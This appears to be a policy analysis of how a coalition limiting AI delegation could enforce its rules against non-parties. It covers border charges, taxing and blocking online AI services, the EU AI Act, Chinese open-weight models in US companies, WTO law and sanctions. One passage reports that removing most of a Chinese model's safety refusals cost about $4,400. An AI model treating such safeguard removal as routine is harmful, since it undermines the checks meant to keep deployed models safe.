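The carbon charge copies a price that European producers already face. An agreement that required engineers to approve designs and managers to run factories would create no such price. Firms would bear the cost through salaries and slower decisions, and the amount would differ from firm to firm. Each party's government would have to estimate this cost for every product, and domestic firms would have good reason to exaggerate it.

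The parties could create a price by taxing AI at home. But if the tax replaced the rule on human control, any firm willing to pay it could automate as much as it liked. The EU avoids the equivalent problem by capping the total number of allowances, and the price follows from the cap. The parties could likewise auction a fixed number of permits to delegate work to AI, but they would first have to agree on what one permit allowed.

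They could also keep the rule and tax the AI use that it still permits. Importers would then pay the same tax as domestic firms. At a rate of 50% on AI spending, the imported arm would cost $72, which is still $28 less than the party's arm. At 750% the prices would match, but domestic employers would pay $7,500 in tax on every $1,000 of permitted AI services their engineers used.

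## Can services delivered online be excluded or taxed?

Import bans and border charges depend on customs officers, but many services never pass through customs. An AI system abroad can keep a firm's books, write its software, draw its designs or advise its customers, and send the results over the internet. AI can do some of this work from start to finish without a factory or technicians, so leakage could happen faster in services than in manufacturing.

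Suppose a company in a non-party state runs an AI bookkeeping service and employs no bookkeepers. It charges a reseller in a party state €70 a month for each customer. The reseller puts its own brand on the service and sells it to 2,000 small firms, including a bakery, for €100 a month each. The bakery uploads its receipts and gets back its accounts and a completed tax return. A human bookkeeper would charge the bakery €400.

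Services have one advantage for enforcement. The factory that made the suspension arm was outside the coalition's reach, but the bakery is in a party state, and the books are its own. Its government could decide that the bakery itself has delegated its bookkeeping to AI, wherever the computers are, and apply the domestic rule on human control without any trade measure. This argument is weaker when the bakery buys something finished, such as a logo, because the foreign designer delegated those decisions to AI.

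### Where a state can still act

A party to the agreement could require every firm to have a qualified person check its accounts, and fine firms that don't. Tax inspectors already examine small firms' books and could ask who prepared them. But a bakery that buys a foreign company's online bookkeeping service through a local reseller may honestly believe that the reseller employs bookkeepers. Visiting 2,000 such customers also costs far more than visiting the one reseller that serves them. The reseller is the better target because it has an office, a bank account and records in the party state. If the government shuts it down, though, the foreign company can find another reseller or sell to the bakery directly.

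Professional licensing would put the duty on whoever approves the accounts. In many countries anyone may keep books, but only licensed people may do certain work, such as auditing large companies. A party could require a licensed accountant to approve every small firm's accounts. The reseller might then hire one accountant for all 2,000 customers, who would have less than five minutes a month for each. A limit of 40 clients per accountant would force it to hire 50 and give each client about four hours. If an accountant costs €6,000 a month, the rule adds €150 per client and raises the price to about €250. The service would still be cheaper than the human bookkeeper, and the accountant would have time to read the books. Some accountants would still sign without reading, and inspectors would struggle to prove it.

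Banks and card companies can refuse to process payments to a foreign supplier. In the United States, the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 requires payment firms to have procedures for blocking payments to illegal gambling sites. In the bookkeeping example, a bank would see nothing odd in the bakery's €100 payment to a local company. It could stop the reseller's monthly transfer of €140,000 only if it knew what the money was for. The foreign company could hide this by collecting the money through a subsidiary in a third country and describing it as a consulting fee.

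App stores can remove the bookkeeping app, and cloud companies in party states can refuse to host the service. This would hurt a company that needs to reach many customers easily. But the bakery can use a web browser instead of an app, and the company can rent servers outside the coalition. A cloud operator might also fail to recognise an automated bookkeeper from the computing bill alone.

A government has more control over public procurement, because it can write conditions into its own contracts. It could refuse to buy from any supplier that uses the service. That would affect the bakery only if it sold bread to public bodies such as schools or hospitals. A supplier also may not know what its subcontractors use.

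A government can also order internet providers to block the service. The company can respond by changing its internet address, and customers can use a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. Blocking still deters people who won't take that trouble. In this case it would probably achieve little, because the bakery connects only to the reseller's website. The reseller can fetch the accounts through a server in a third country. To stop that, the government might have to block a whole hosting company, along with thousands of unrelated businesses that use it.

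### Value-added tax on foreign services

Governments already tax many services that arrive over the internet. Value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption, is generally due in the customer's country when a company sells to consumers across borders. A company outside the EU that sells services to European consumers can register in one member state, file a single return there and pay what it owes across the bloc. *EU online sellers declared €38.8 billion in VAT through one-stop systems* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that such companies declared €3.2 billion in VAT for 2025. At the end of that year 6,076 of these companies were registered, 8% more than a year earlier, which works out to about €527,000 per registered company. The €38.8 billion total also includes VAT on sales within the EU and on small parcels from outside it.

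These figures show that thousands of foreign companies will pay a tax on services, but they don't give a compliance rate, because they cover only the VAT that companies declared. Nobody knows how much other companies should have declared and did not. *Continued growth in revenue and registrations confirms success* (European Commission, 2025) described the previous year's total of more than €33 billion as revenue that governments had collected, but the Commission's full report (European Commission, 2025) called it VAT declared. Large streaming and software companies probably account for much of the money from services. They have brands and European assets to protect, and a small bookkeeping company abroad may not.

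Nigeria also requires foreign digital suppliers to register, charge VAT and pay it to the government. But in October 2026 its revenue service had still not defined how its electronic invoicing rules applied to them, according to allAfrica's *Non-Resident Digital Suppliers Face Uncertainty Over Nigeria's E-Invoicing* (2026). Lie and Anggaraita's *Indonesian roundup* (2026) describes Indonesia's new mechanism for collecting VAT on foreign digital transactions.

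When a business buys from a foreign business, it usually reports the VAT itself, which is called the reverse charge. At a 20% rate, the reseller would declare €14 on each €70 it pays the foreign company and normally deduct the same €14. The government gains no money at this step, but the reseller's tax return now shows €140,000 a month of imported services, which the government could use as the basis for an AI charge.

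From April 2027, Britain will narrow its reverse charge to customers registered for VAT, according to The VAT Team's *The Budget and VAT* (2026). Foreign suppliers to unregistered businesses will have to register in Britain, and their unregistered customers will pay more VAT. Britain will therefore rely on companies its inspectors can't easily visit to collect VAT from the smallest customers.

A government can reduce this problem by making a platform pay the tax, so that the tax office deals with one platform instead of thousands of sellers. EU law can treat an app store as the seller of other companies' apps, and *Intermediary or supplier?* (Matesanz, 2026) examines recent court rulings on when a platform counts as the supplier. Nordqvist notes that platforms for short-term lets and passenger transport will have new VAT duties from July 2028 where the host or driver doesn't collect the tax,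 though member states may wait until 2030.

VAT would not help the human bookkeeper compete. If the bakery has registered for VAT, it reclaims the tax on either service and still saves €300 a month with AI. If it hasn't, it pays €120 for the AI service or €480 for the bookkeeper, and the saving grows to €360. To remove the saving, the coalition would need a charge of €300 that the bakery could not reclaim, which is 300% of the reseller's price. The foreign company would have much more reason to hide its sales from this charge than from VAT. It can pass VAT on without losing its advantage over rivals, because VAT applies to domestic and foreign services alike, but a 300% charge would remove that advantage.

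The tax office would also need to know how the company produced the accounts, since a foreign firm with human bookkeepers should not pay an AI charge. Collecting VAT requires only the price of the service and the customer's location. The success of VAT is therefore good evidence that a coalition could collect a modest tax on all imported bookkeeping, but much weaker evidence that it could identify automated bookkeeping and tax it heavily enough to keep it out of the market.

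### The EU AI Act's output rule

The EU already regulates some foreign AI according to where people use its output. Article 2(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies the law to providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in its work.

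If the party state were in the EU, this rule would probably cover the bookkeeping company as both provider and deployer, because the bakery would use the accounts in the Union even if the system never left the company's home country. The reseller would also have duties. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a firm that brings a system onto the EU market under a foreign company's name is an importer, but this reseller uses its own brand, so its role is less clear.

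The rule leaves other cases uncertain too. Suppose the company keeps the books of a Swiss shop, and the shop sends them to its owner in France without telling the company. The output is then used in the Union, so the wording of Article 2 would cover the company. But an introductory paragraph of the act refers to output "intended to be used" there, and the company never intended that. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) describes this difference in wording as slight but material.

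Lawyers also disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers AI that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo 2025) gives four readings of Article 2 that would cover such use, then considers the objections. The answer could matter for a company that uses AI to prepare accounts and sells them without giving customers access to the AI. The Act's rule on AI output used in the EU fits goods poorly. If a foreign factory used AI to design a suspension arm, a court might well decide that the output was the design, which the factory used abroad, and not the arm itself.

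Being covered creates few duties by itself, because most depend on how risky the use is. The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026.

| Date | Rules that start to apply | Effect on the bookkeeping company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models | They fall on the developer of the model it uses |
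| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement | It must tell customers when they are chatting with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without consent | None |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses | None, unless it adds one of those uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | None |

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applications and scoring people's credit among the high-risk uses. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them, which is the closest the act comes to limiting delegation. Bookkeeping isn't on the list, so the company could automate all of it and still comply. A coalition could borrow the output rule but would have to write its own limit on delegation.

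The rules for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up supervisory systems. The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023, and European Parliament Research reports that the first one appeared only in October 2026. Standards for how much a firm may delegate would probably take at least as long.

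There is no clear sign that a regulator has used the output rule against a foreign company. Most of the act has been enforceable for only four months, and the high-risk duties that would matter most do not apply for another year. Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the EU would also be difficult. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU, which gives regulators a contact, but a company willing to ignore the act could ignore that duty too. Regulators would probably have to act against the reseller instead.

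### Chinese models in American companies

Payment controls, blocking and the VAT record all depend on a continuing link between the foreign company and its customers. There is no such link with an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the numerical values the model learned in training, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The reseller could replace the foreign service with a free model from the same country. Nothing would cross the border after the download, including the €140,000 a month that the reseller now sends abroad.

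American companies already use Chinese models in this way. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation of three such companies. The holiday-rental company Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told investigators that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no contract with one. A bank or customs service would therefore have found no import.

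A model's origin can also be hidden when the model is built into another product. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The committees therefore want an "AI bill of materials", a list that lets buyers trace the models behind a product. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees also found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model library over the previous year. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since a developer may download a model and never run it in a business.

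The two Republican chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen expect removing Chinese AI to take years and cost taxpayers billions too.

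Their own evidence suggests that many companies could switch faster than that. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but said it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. Changing a model requires no physical work, unlike replacing equipment on a phone mast. Finding every copy may be harder, because companies can adapt and rename models before passing them on. The investigation covered only three companies, so it is unclear how typical DoorDash is.

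The chairmen's recommendations would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with limited waivers, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, but most private companies could keep using them. The chairmen also want American developers to build competitive open models, because the best American one ranked tenth in a recent comparison, behind six Chinese models. Competitive American models would reduce dependence on China but not automation, since Airbnb's customers would still be talking to an AI system.

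A coalition might ask developers to build the limit into open models, so that a bookkeeping model, for example, would refuse to file accounts without a person's approval. Users could probably remove the limit. The committees reported that the safeguards on the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu originally blocked about 95% of requests, and that cutting the rate to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400.

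Once the reseller runs the model itself, the coalition faces a domestic violation. The licensing rule would still apply, and inspectors could still visit the reseller's office. But an agreement on delegation would require more of companies than the chairmen do. DoorDash's six months is an estimate for replacing one model with another, while the bakery would have to return to a human bookkeeper. After several years of cheap AI services, many bookkeepers would have retired or found other work, with few trainees to replace them.

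## Would the measures survive trade law?

If a coalition restricted trade with outsiders, most of those outsiders would be countries whose goods its members have promised to admit. Many of these promises are in the treaties of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, including the United States, China and every EU country. A member that thinks another has broken a promise can ask for a panel, usually three trade specialists, to judge the dispute. Until 2019 the losing side could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, and panels still look to its past rulings for guidance. A panel first decides whether a measure breaks a rule, then whether an exception excuses it. Almost any trade measure against outsiders would break at least one rule, so the outcome of most cases would depend on whether an exception applies.

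### Equal treatment

The main treaty on trade in goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (Garg 2026) treats two of its rules as central to the system. The most-favoured-nation rule requires a member to treat all its trading partners equally, and the national treatment rule requires it to treat imports no worse than domestic goods. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a party state that admits suspension arms from one WTO member must admit like suspension arms from every other member on the same terms. A measure that applies only because a state is outside an AI agreement therefore breaks that rule.

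Both rules apply only between "like products". Panels compare their physical properties, uses, tariff classification and appeal to consumers. An arm from the automated factory and one from the human-run factory would match on at least the first three. Some buyers might prefer the human-made arm, but most car buyers never learn who designed it. In a 2001 case the Appellate Body accepted that a health risk can make two building materials unlike, but that risk came from asbestos fibres in the product itself.

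This is why process rules are so disputed. In the 1990s, two GATT panels ruled against American bans on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins, partly because the fishing method did not change the tuna. GATT members never adopted those reports, and later rulings have been more favorable to process rules. A panel today would probably still treat the two arms as like products, but it would let the importing country defend its rule under the exceptions.

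A rule can break these non-discrimination provisions without naming any country. Panels have asked whether a measure has a "detrimental impact" on one member's goods compared with like goods from elsewhere. *The U.S. Critique of the Appellate Body's GATT Non-Discrimination Jurisprudence* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2020) discusses the United States' objection that the treaty forbids only discrimination based on origin. Under the detrimental-impact test, a requirement that human engineers approve every design could be a breach if it mainly hurt one heavily automated exporter.

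### Import bans and border taxes

The GATT also forbids members to ban imports or limit their quantity. They may charge tariffs, but only up to the maximum each has promised for each product. If a party state had promised to charge no more than 3% on car parts, it could collect $2.10 on the $70 arm, but closing the price gap would take a $30 charge, which is a 43% tariff.

A government can avoid the rule against import bans by applying the same product requirement to domestic and foreign goods, even if customs officers enforce it at the border. A panel would then judge the requirement under national treatment. Lawyers disagree about whether this works for a rule about how a product is made.

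A member may also add a border charge equal to an internal tax on like domestic goods, or on something used to make them. In 1970 a GATT working party agreed that governments could adjust for taxes on products, such as VAT, but not for taxes on income or payrolls. Its members disagreed about taxes on inputs used up in production, such as energy. In 1987 a GATT panel let the United States tax imported chemicals made from ingredients that it taxed at home.

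A tax on computing would fall into the disputed group, because a factory uses up computing much as it uses up electricity. A charge on wages saved is probably the best basis economically, but it would have a weaker legal case because it resembles a payroll tax. The provision also covers only taxes, so it would not cover a border charge meant to match a rule that makes firms employ engineers. The EU's carbon charge raises a similar question, since European producers buy allowances rather than pay a tax in the ordinary sense.

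### The general exceptions

Article XX of the GATT lists aims that can excuse a breach. They include protecting public morals, protecting human, animal or plant life or health, and conserving exhaustible natural resources, but not saving jobs. The list also covers goods made by prisoners, so its drafters accepted at least one restriction based on who did the work.

A measure defended on grounds of morals or health must be "necessary". According to Trager and colleagues, panels weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a reasonably available alternative would restrict trade less. The measure must then satisfy the article's opening clause, which forbids disguised restrictions on trade and arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. Governments have often passed the first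 stage and failed the second.

The leading case, *US–Shrimp*, concerned an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from trawl nets. According to UNEP, the ban basically exempted only shrimp caught by small-scale fishers or by trawlers using turtle excluder devices like those authorised in the United States. These devices are hatches that let turtles escape the net. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban served to conserve turtles, but found that the United States had applied it unfairly. American officials required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as their own, and had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the Asian complainants. They also turned away shrimp caught with the right devices if the boat's home country was not certified.

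In 1999 the United States began to accept foreign programmes "comparable in effectiveness" to its own. It opened talks with Asian countries and admitted properly caught shrimp from uncertified countries. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. According to the IATP, an American research group, the Appellate Body saw an important difference between demanding the same programme and demanding an equally effective one. An importing country may therefore make access to its market depend on another government's policy, provided it leaves that government some choice and makes a serious effort to negotiate.

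*EC–Seal Products* shows that the harm may take place entirely abroad. In 2009 the EU banned the sale of seal products because many Europeans considered the hunts cruel, but it exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Canada and Norway complained. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, even though a seal fur doesn't show how the animal died. But the Inuit exception failed the opening clause, because it had mainly helped Greenland, the EU had done less for Canada's Inuit, and Inuit hunts could be cruel too. The EU then tightened the exception and kept the ban.

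A coalition could similarly argue that its citizens find it wrong to leave certain decisions to machines. Panels give members some freedom to define their own morals, but expect a link between the moral concern and the restricted goods. In 2020 a panel considered American tariffs on Chinese goods, which the United States had defended as a moral response to stolen technology. The panel accepted that public morals could cover such conduct, but found that the United States had not explained how taxing the chosen products would help.

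### Labels and standards

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers many product requirements and labels. These must not discriminate or restrict trade more than necessary, and governments should base them on international standards where these exist. In *US–Tuna II*, the United States admitted Mexican tuna but withheld the "dolphin-safe" label if the crew had chased dolphins to find the fish, and major American retailers wanted the label.

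In 2012 the Appellate Body ruled for Mexico because the United States was strict about the method Mexico's fleet used but lenient about other methods that also killed dolphins. The United States then matched its requirements to the risk in each fishery and won in 2018, ten years after Mexico's first complaint. In the meantime, an arbitrator authorised Mexico to retaliate by up to $163 million a year.

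The WTO Appellate Body also held in the dolphin case that a dolphin-protection standard was not an international standard, because countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. A coalition that chose its own members would have the same difficulty, while an AI organisation open to every WTO member would have a better claim to set international standards. It is uncertain whether the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade would cover a rule on delegation. In the seal case, the Appellate Body rejected the panel's grounds for treating the ban as a technical regulation and left open whether it qualified as a rule on production methods.

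### Online services

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) gives governments more freedom. The most-favoured-nation rule covers nearly all services, but the duties to admit foreign suppliers and treat them as well as domestic ones apply only to sectors that a member has listed. If the party state never listed online bookkeeping, it could exclude the automated bookkeeping company, as long as it treated similar companies from other countries the same way. If it listed the sector without conditions in the 1990s, that commitment probably covers a service run by AI.

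In *US–Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda complained that American law prevented its online casinos from serving American customers. The United States said it had never intended to open its gambling market, but in 2005 the Appellate Body found that an old American commitment on "recreational services" included gambling. It treated the ban on online supply as a quota of zero. It also accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals and public order, given risks such as money laundering and gambling by children. The defence still failed, because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. A party that barred the foreign bookkeeping company while letting its own firms sell equally automated bookkeeping would lose for the same reason.

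Taxing the service at the border has become easier in one respect, because the WTO's 1998 moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions expired in March 2026 (Jose, 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*). The United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two years. A General Council meeting in October ended without restoring it, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

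The moratorium was a political promise that no panel could enforce. Its members also never settled whether it covered the content of a transmission or only the signal that carries it. The answer determines whether the bookkeeping company would be taxed on its €70 monthly fee or on the trivial cost of sending a file.

Many governments have since renewed the promise among themselves. A group of 67 members is implementing an e-commerce agreement that permanently bars such duties between its participants, and 23 members made a similar declaration that took effect on 8 May. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) lists 66 members in the first group, with about 70% of world trade. Other trade agreements contain the same ban, so the lapse should have little immediate effect, according to Hogan Lovells' *MC14*. An AI coalition would have to check whether its members had made this promise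 to the country they wanted to tax. Members can still charge internal taxes such as VAT, but GATS forbids them to tax foreign suppliers more heavily than domestic ones in sectors they have fully opened.

### The security exception

Both treaties let a member take action that "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". This exception covers nuclear materials, trade that supplies a military, and action in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". It also covers measures that members take under the UN Charter to maintain international peace and security. For decades some governments, including the United States, argued that no panel could question a member's use of the exception.

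In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), the first WTO panel to rule on the national security exception held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and that ordinary political or economic differences were not enough. Ukraine had complained that Russia blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel ruled for Russia because Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, and the restrictions were plausibly connected to it. A member therefore has wide freedom to choose its response once there is a real emergency.

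The United States defended its 2018 tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium by arguing that excess production abroad threatened the domestic industries on which its security depended. In December 2022, WTO panels in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye found that this was not an emergency in international relations, which the United States had to show to justify the tariffs on security grounds. The United States rejected the rulings.

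A coalition that shut out cheap AI-made goods would make much the same argument as the United States made about steel. It would have a stronger case for withholding advanced chips from a state likely to use them in its armed forces. A UN Security Council resolution requiring sanctions would also help, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it.

### The case for AI trade controls

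Trager and colleagues argue in a legal appendix that WTO law would probably allow controls on imports and exports of AI products. The International AI Organization they propose would set standards to protect people's lives and safety, which are valid aims under WTO exceptions. They argue that the controls would also fit the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, because members would be applying internationally agreed standards. They consider the aim important enough to justify heavy restrictions, so they expect the controls to pass the necessity test as long as the controls reduce the risks effectively. They also rely on the security exception.

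This argument is reasonably strong for dangerous models but weaker for ordinary automation. A panel would ask whether the real aim was to protect jobs. Ministers' speeches about saving factories would count against the coalition, as would a charge based on wages saved. Regulating who makes important decisions would be easier to defend than requiring a minimum number of employees, which would look like job protection. The GATT has a separate procedure, called a safeguard, for temporary relief from a damaging surge of imports. A member normally has to apply it to all exporting countries, whether or not they have signed an AI agreement.

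The condition that the controls be effective is also harder to meet. A product ban contributes little to human control if inspectors cannot tell which factories have such control, and presuming at the border that factories lack it would wrongly exclude goods from some that have it. The target country could propose a less restrictive alternative, such as labelling or voluntary audits, and the coalition would have to explain why that wouldn't work.

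Under the plan to certify whole states, a careful firm in an uncertified state would lose its customers, just as boats with turtle excluder devices did under the first American shrimp rules. Shutting out such firms puts pressure on their governments, but it is also the feature of the plan most likely to fail the opening clause. The organisation could probably fix this by letting firms in uncertified states apply for their own certificates, though that would reduce the pressure.

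### Three possible measures

The coalition could offer certificates to compliant firms anywhere, charge imports at the border, or ban all goods from non-parties. The table gives the likely result for each, from the strongest legal case to the weakest.

| Measure | Rules it would probably break | Best defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate open to compliant firms anywhere | The rule against import bans, or national treatment | Public morals | Honest firms may be unable to prove compliance |
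| Border charge | The maximum tariff, if the charge exceeds an equal tax at home | An equal internal tax, or public morals | Officials would mostly be estimating, and the aim looks like protecting jobs |
| Ban on all goods from non-parties | Most-favoured-nation treatment and the rule against import bans | Security | It covers goods that have nothing to do with AI |

The certificate comes first because it would follow the revised shrimp rules. The human-run factory in the non-party state could keep exporting, and the automated factory could qualify by giving people real authority. The coalition would still have to apply the same requirement at home, accept equally effective alternatives, and give applicants a fair hearing.

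The wildlife-trade treaty CITES provides a precedent. It allows its parties to trade with a non-party that issues documents comparable to their own permits (de Anzizu, 2023, *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). Traders then used non-parties to make illegal wildlife look legal, so the parties began to require each non-party to tell the treaty's secretariat which authorities issue the documents. An AI certificate would need similar checks on the auditors.

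A border charge would be the legally safest measure if it merely matched a real domestic tax on AI services, but a moderate tax would close little of the price gap. A charge large enough to close the gap would have to be justified under the exceptions. It restricts trade less than a ban, which helps show that it is necessary, but a panel could ask how paying it restored human control. Automatically exempting goods from every party to the agreement would also breach the most-favoured-nation rule.

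The complete ban would put the most pressure on a government, but it has the weakest legal defence because it would fail most of the tests. De Anzizu argues that trade measures against non-parties should mirror those between the parties, since otherwise they may look discriminatory or protectionist. No party would forbid its own farmers to sell human-picked coffee, so a ban on such coffee from a non-party would not match any rule between the parties. The coalition could hardly call the ban necessary when a certificate was available, so its only remaining defence would be the security exception.

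### Russia's case against the carbon charge

A current dispute may clarify how far a border charge can rely on estimates. On 25 September 2026 the WTO's members set up a panel to examine the EU's carbon charge and an alleged export subsidy in its carbon market, according to Ziegler (2026), *Panel to review EU carbon border adjustment mechanism and emissions trading scheme*. Russia had asked for talks in May 2025, but the EU declined. In July 2026 the EU blocked Russia's first request for a panel, which a member can do only once.

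Russia objects to the method for calculating emissions, the default values and the verification requirements, among other things, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns*. Russia also challenges the free allowances that European producers receive. The EU has used exports and imports to decide which industries are at risk of leakage and qualify for them. Russia argues, as Garg explains, that this makes the allowances depend partly on exporting, which would make them a prohibited subsidy.

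In EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), the EU defends the charge as an even-handed climate measure and states that it has effectively suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security interests. EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026) reports that the EU will still take part, but will deal only with the panel and not with Russia directly. If the panel decided the case on security grounds, other exporters might learn little about the charge itself. Bangkokbiznews (2026) reports that Thailand and 17 other countries and economies have reserved the right to take part as third parties.

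The default values matter most for AI. A panel might find it unfair to charge an Indian mill for estimated emissions plus a mark-up, or might accept this because the mill can submit its own figures. Either way, an AI charge would be harder to defend, because few factories could replace the estimates with reliable figures.

Another case could test measures based on a judgement about a whole country. On 24 November, Brazil asked for a panel on two American duties, of 25% and 12.5%, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The 12.5% duty followed the investigation into forced labour. The United States blocked Brazil's first request.

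### Rulings without an appeal court

WTO panels still rule on disputes, but a losing government can prevent a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments. On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked them for the 102nd time, rejecting a proposal from 132 members. It objects that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments never agreed to.

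A panel report becomes binding when the WTO's members adopt it, which they cannot do while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore stall the case by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases. Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) reports that the United States did this in February 2026 after losing a dispute over tax credits. The EU supports restoring the Appellate Body, but it also appealed a ruling on Indonesian biodiesel in 2025, according to Biofuels Digest's *EU appeals WTO’s decision on Indonesian biodiesel* (2025).

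Some rulings still take effect. The EU chose not to appeal a ruling on its duties on Indonesian fatty acids, and WTO members adopted the report in August 2026 (Freight News, *WTO members adopt panel report regarding EU duties on fatty acids*, 2026). Some members have also agreed to send appeals to arbitration under a substitute arrangement. The EU and China belong to it, but the United States and Indonesia do not. If a coalition included the EU and restricted Chinese goods, China could probably get a binding ruling against the EU, but it could not get one against the United States.

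A government can keep its measure even after a binding ruling against it. If it does, the winner may ask to suspend trade concessions of equivalent value. After the gambling case, arbitrators allowed Antigua to suspend up to $21 million a year in protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property, but the United States still did not open its market. A large coalition could accept such a penalty to keep its AI measure, although a large non-party could impose far more damage.

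The paralysis therefore makes it easier for both sides to keep unlawful measures in place. A non-party that loses market access might retaliate at once, without going to a panel first. A legally careful design would still help the coalition, because governments considering joining would want to know that it was not simply protecting its own industries.

### Getting permission in advance

The coalition could ask the WTO to waive its rules, as governments did for restrictions on conflict diamonds, the rough diamonds that rebels in countries such as Sierra Leone and Angola sold to pay for wars. Under the Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, participating governments certify each shipment as free of conflict diamonds and trade rough diamonds only with other participants. This ban on trade with non-participants conflicts with the most-favoured-nation rule and the rule against import bans. In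 May 2003 the WTO granted 11 members a temporary waiver, which members have since renewed several times.

The diamond waiver covered one product, and the scheme it protected had UN support and already included most of the diamond trade. An AI waiver could cover half the economy and would be aimed at a fellow member. The treaty allows three-quarters of members to grant a waiver, but in practice members decide by consensus, so the target could block it. Making the AI agreement part of the WTO system would also require consensus. The 67-member e-commerce agreement restricts nobody's trade, but objectors are still keeping it out, as Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) explains.

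The parties could also write the trade measure into the AI treaty, as they did in the Montreal Protocol. A party that had agreed to the measure would find it hard to complain about it later. But the treaty would not bind a non-party, which would keep all its WTO rights. In a 2006 dispute over genetically modified crops, a panel held that it did not have to take account of a treaty to which some WTO members did not belong. The treaty would still be useful evidence that the coalition had negotiated and was pursuing a shared aim, as the Appellate Body's reasoning in the shrimp case suggests. No government challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade bans at the WTO, so there is no ruling on them for a coalition to rely on.

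The most-favoured-nation rule may change. The United States repeated in October that reforming it is a priority. A weaker rule would make it easier for a coalition to favour its own members, and just as much easier for non-parties to give each other better terms than they give the coalition.

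## What do sanctions achieve against a determined state?

A coalition willing to ignore WTO rulings would still need its measures to change what non-parties do. Governments have used economic sanctions to try to change each other's policies for more than a century. Estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from about 4% to 67%, mainly because researchers disagree about what to count.

### Counting successes

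*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 sanctions campaigns that began between 1914 and 2000, with 204 outcomes because some campaigns had more than one target or aim. It gives each outcome a score from 1 to 4 for how far the sender (the country using sanctions) achieved its aim, and another for how much the sanctions contributed. An outcome counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. A sender that got everything it wanted (4) when sanctions played only a minor part (2) therefore scores 8, a failure, while one that got part of what it wanted (3) with a modest contribution from sanctions (3) scores 9, a success.

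By this test, 34% of the outcomes were successes. The rate varied with what the sanctioning country demanded and with the two countries' relations before the dispute.

| Aim of the sanctions | All targets | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a political prisoner | 51% | 50% | 68% | 13% |
| Change of government, or democracy | 31% | 46% | 22% | 15% |
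| End to a minor military adventure | 21% | 20% | 33% | 0% |
| Weaker armed forces | 31% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Other major policy change, such as giving up territory | 30% | 56% | 29% | 0% |
| All aims | 34% | 46% | 33% | 19% |

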